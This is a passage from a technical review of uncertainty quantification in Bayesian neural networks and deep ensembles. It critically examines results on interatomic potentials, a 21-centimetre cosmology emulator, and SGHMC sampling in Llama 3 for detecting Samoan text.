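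Ten times as much data from a longer simulation neither removed the holes nor significantly reduced the error. An ordinary simulation rarely visits high-energy configurations, so running it for longer adds little information about them. The researchers recommend collecting more varied configurations instead.

With the failed simulations included again, the intervals from eight chains and from the ensemble mostly covered the true free energy surface. Their width is a useful warning, but the extra width came from simulations stuck in holes, so this coverage doesn't mean that the methods accounted for the error from fitting forces.

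### Variational networks and ensembles on crystals and molecules

In *Bayesian Neural Networks versus deep ensembles for uncertainty quantification*, Farris, Artrith and colleagues (2025) compared ensembles of five networks with two variational methods: the usual mean-field Gaussian, and the radial method, which scales the random deviations of all the weights by one shared random number. The study didn't use Markov chain sampling, so its results can't show how a sampled posterior would have performed.

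The main dataset contained 7,815 structures of titanium dioxide. The researchers always tested on the same random tenth and trained on either all of the remaining data or 20% of it. The table shows the energy results for the smaller training set. The rank correlation measures whether structures with larger predicted uncertainty also had larger errors.

| Method | Root mean squared error (meV/atom) | Mean predicted standard deviation (meV/atom) | Calibration error | Log-likelihood | Rank correlation |
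|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-field | 259 | 115 | 0.27 | 0.5 | 0.28 |
| Radial | 466 | 45 | 0.05 | −58 | 0.19 |
| Ensemble | 291 | 46 | 0.20 | 3.3 | 0.45 |

The radial method had the best calibration error but an extremely poor log-likelihood. Calibration error depends on how many values fall outside the intervals, not how far outside they fall, so a few structures with huge errors and small predicted uncertainties hardly change it. The ensemble also made large errors, and its average uncertainty was almost the same as the radial method's. Its log-likelihood could be good only because it assigned much larger uncertainties to the structures with the worst errors. This behaviour is more useful for unfamiliar structures, although every test structure came from the same dataset as the training data.

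On a dataset of small organic molecules, the variational methods had slightly lower root mean squared errors than the ensemble (13.3 and 13.0 meV/atom, compared with 15.2). But the ensemble's uncertainties again tracked its errors better, with a rank correlation of 0.44 compared with 0.15 and 0.11.

Ranking configurations well by uncertainty is enough for choosing which ones to add to the training data. *Bayesian E(3)-Equivariant Interatomic Potential with Iterative Restratification of Many-body Message Passing* (2025) reports that choosing by model disagreement worked better than choosing at random. A 95% interval for an energy also requires the uncertainties to be the right size.

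### The 21-centimetre emulator

Neutral hydrogen in the early universe emitted radio waves with a wavelength of 21 centimetres. Astronomers use this signal to study how the first stars and galaxies ionised the hydrogen, which requires predicting the signal for many possible parameter values. Simulations are slow, so astronomers train networks called emulators to imitate them. *From ANN to BNN* describes emulators whose weights are sampled with NUTS, and lists large epistemic uncertainty at out-of-distribution inputs as one advantage of Bayesian networks.

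None of its experiments tests this claim. The researchers ran simulations on a regular grid of 7,200 combinations of three parameters and set aside 50 random combinations for testing. With the full training set, almost every test point had training points right next to it on the grid. The intervals widened when they trained on random subsets of 1,000 and 500 points, so the uncertainty does respond to the amount of data, but these smaller sets still covered the whole parameter range.

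The published check of the power spectrum, which measures the signal's strength at different length scales, is also lenient. For one test combination, the true values at all seven length scales lay within three standard deviations of the mean. If the reported standard deviations were half the correct size, three of them would equal 1.5 correct ones, which cover 87% of a Gaussian. The emulator would then still pass this check 37% of the time if the seven errors were independent.

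The emulator's uncertainty plausibly widens somewhat outside the grid, because its activation function grows linearly for positive inputs, like ReLU. How much it widens depends on the weight prior and on how well the chain explored. The power spectrum emulator has about 10,700 weights and biases, and the researchers ran NUTS for 1,000 steps, half of them warm-up, because more steps took longer without considerably improving the predictions. But good predictions on the grid don't rule out that the chain missed a posterior mode that behaves differently outside it.

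The efficiency of the ionising sources runs from 10 to 200 on the grid, so an easy, direct test would be to train only on values below 150 and measure coverage above that. Haußmann and colleagues did evaluate several methods outside the training range, in a regression with one input. Inside the range, a Gaussian process, a variational network, an ensemble and conformal prediction gave similar intervals. Outside it, the modelling assumptions determined the intervals, and conformal prediction's coverage guarantee no longer applied.

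Noise makes epistemic uncertainty harder to check in this field. In *Comparison of Bayesian inference methods using the Loreli II database* (2024), a variational network for 21-centimetre signals had epistemic uncertainty ten times smaller than its aleatoric uncertainty. If both figures are standard deviations, omitting the epistemic part would narrow the predictive interval by only about 0.5%.

### Llama 3 and text in Samoan

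In *Scalable Bayesian Learning with posteriors*, Duffield, Donatella and colleagues (2024) applied sampling to a much larger network, the language model Llama 3 with 8 billion weights. They sampled only the 218 million weights in its last attention layer, which combines information from different positions in the text, and kept the rest fixed. They trained on English-language science textbooks, ran ten chains of SGHMC in parallel and kept the last sample from each.

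For the test, they removed the last word from each of 100 English scientific statements and had the models predict it, then repeated this with the statements translated into Samoan. The two scores were the total entropy of the averaged prediction and its epistemic part, the same split as for the image classifiers. An AUC-ROC above 0.5 means Samoan statements usually scored higher than English ones.

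| Model | AUC-ROC, total entropy | AUC-ROC, epistemic part | Loss on English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 without further training | 0.62 | – | 4.68 |
| One network trained by gradient descent | 0.80 | – | 4.20 |
| One SGHMC chain | 0.85 | 0.17 | 4.28 |
| Ten SGHMC chains | 0.90 | 0.95 | 4.40 |

Sommer and Rügamer cite the rise from 0.80 to 0.95 as evidence that sampling works at scale, but that rise combines two changes. Going from one trained network to ten chains raised the score from 0.80 to 0.90, and using only the epistemic part raised it to 0.95. A deep ensemble can also separate out the epistemic part, which a single network can't. Without a baseline of ten ordinarily trained networks, the experiment therefore can't show whether the gain came from sampling or from having ten models. Duffield and colleagues point out that with a lot of data, the noise that distinguishes their chains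 from ordinary training becomes very small.

The single chain's AUC-ROC of 0.17 is far below chance, so its samples usually disagreed more about English than about Samoan. Duffield and colleagues suggest that the chain stayed in one mode. That would explain why its samples hardly disagreed, but not why the order was reversed, because AUC-ROC depends only on the order of the scores, not their size.

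For the same reason, the AUC-ROC of 0.95 gives no information about coverage. It would be the same if every epistemic uncertainty were a hundred times smaller. Samoan is also an easy case, since a short list of common English words would separate the two sets of statements. An English question about a subject the textbooks don't cover would be a harder test, and probably closer to what users need.

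Better detection also didn't improve predictions in Samoan. The average loss was 9.83 for ten chains and 9.87 for the single trained network, so both typically gave the correct word a probability of about 1 in 19,000. A low probability for the correct word doesn't by itself show that a model is overconfident, since it may have spread its probability over many words. Checking for overconfidence would require comparing the model's confidence in Samoan with its accuracy.
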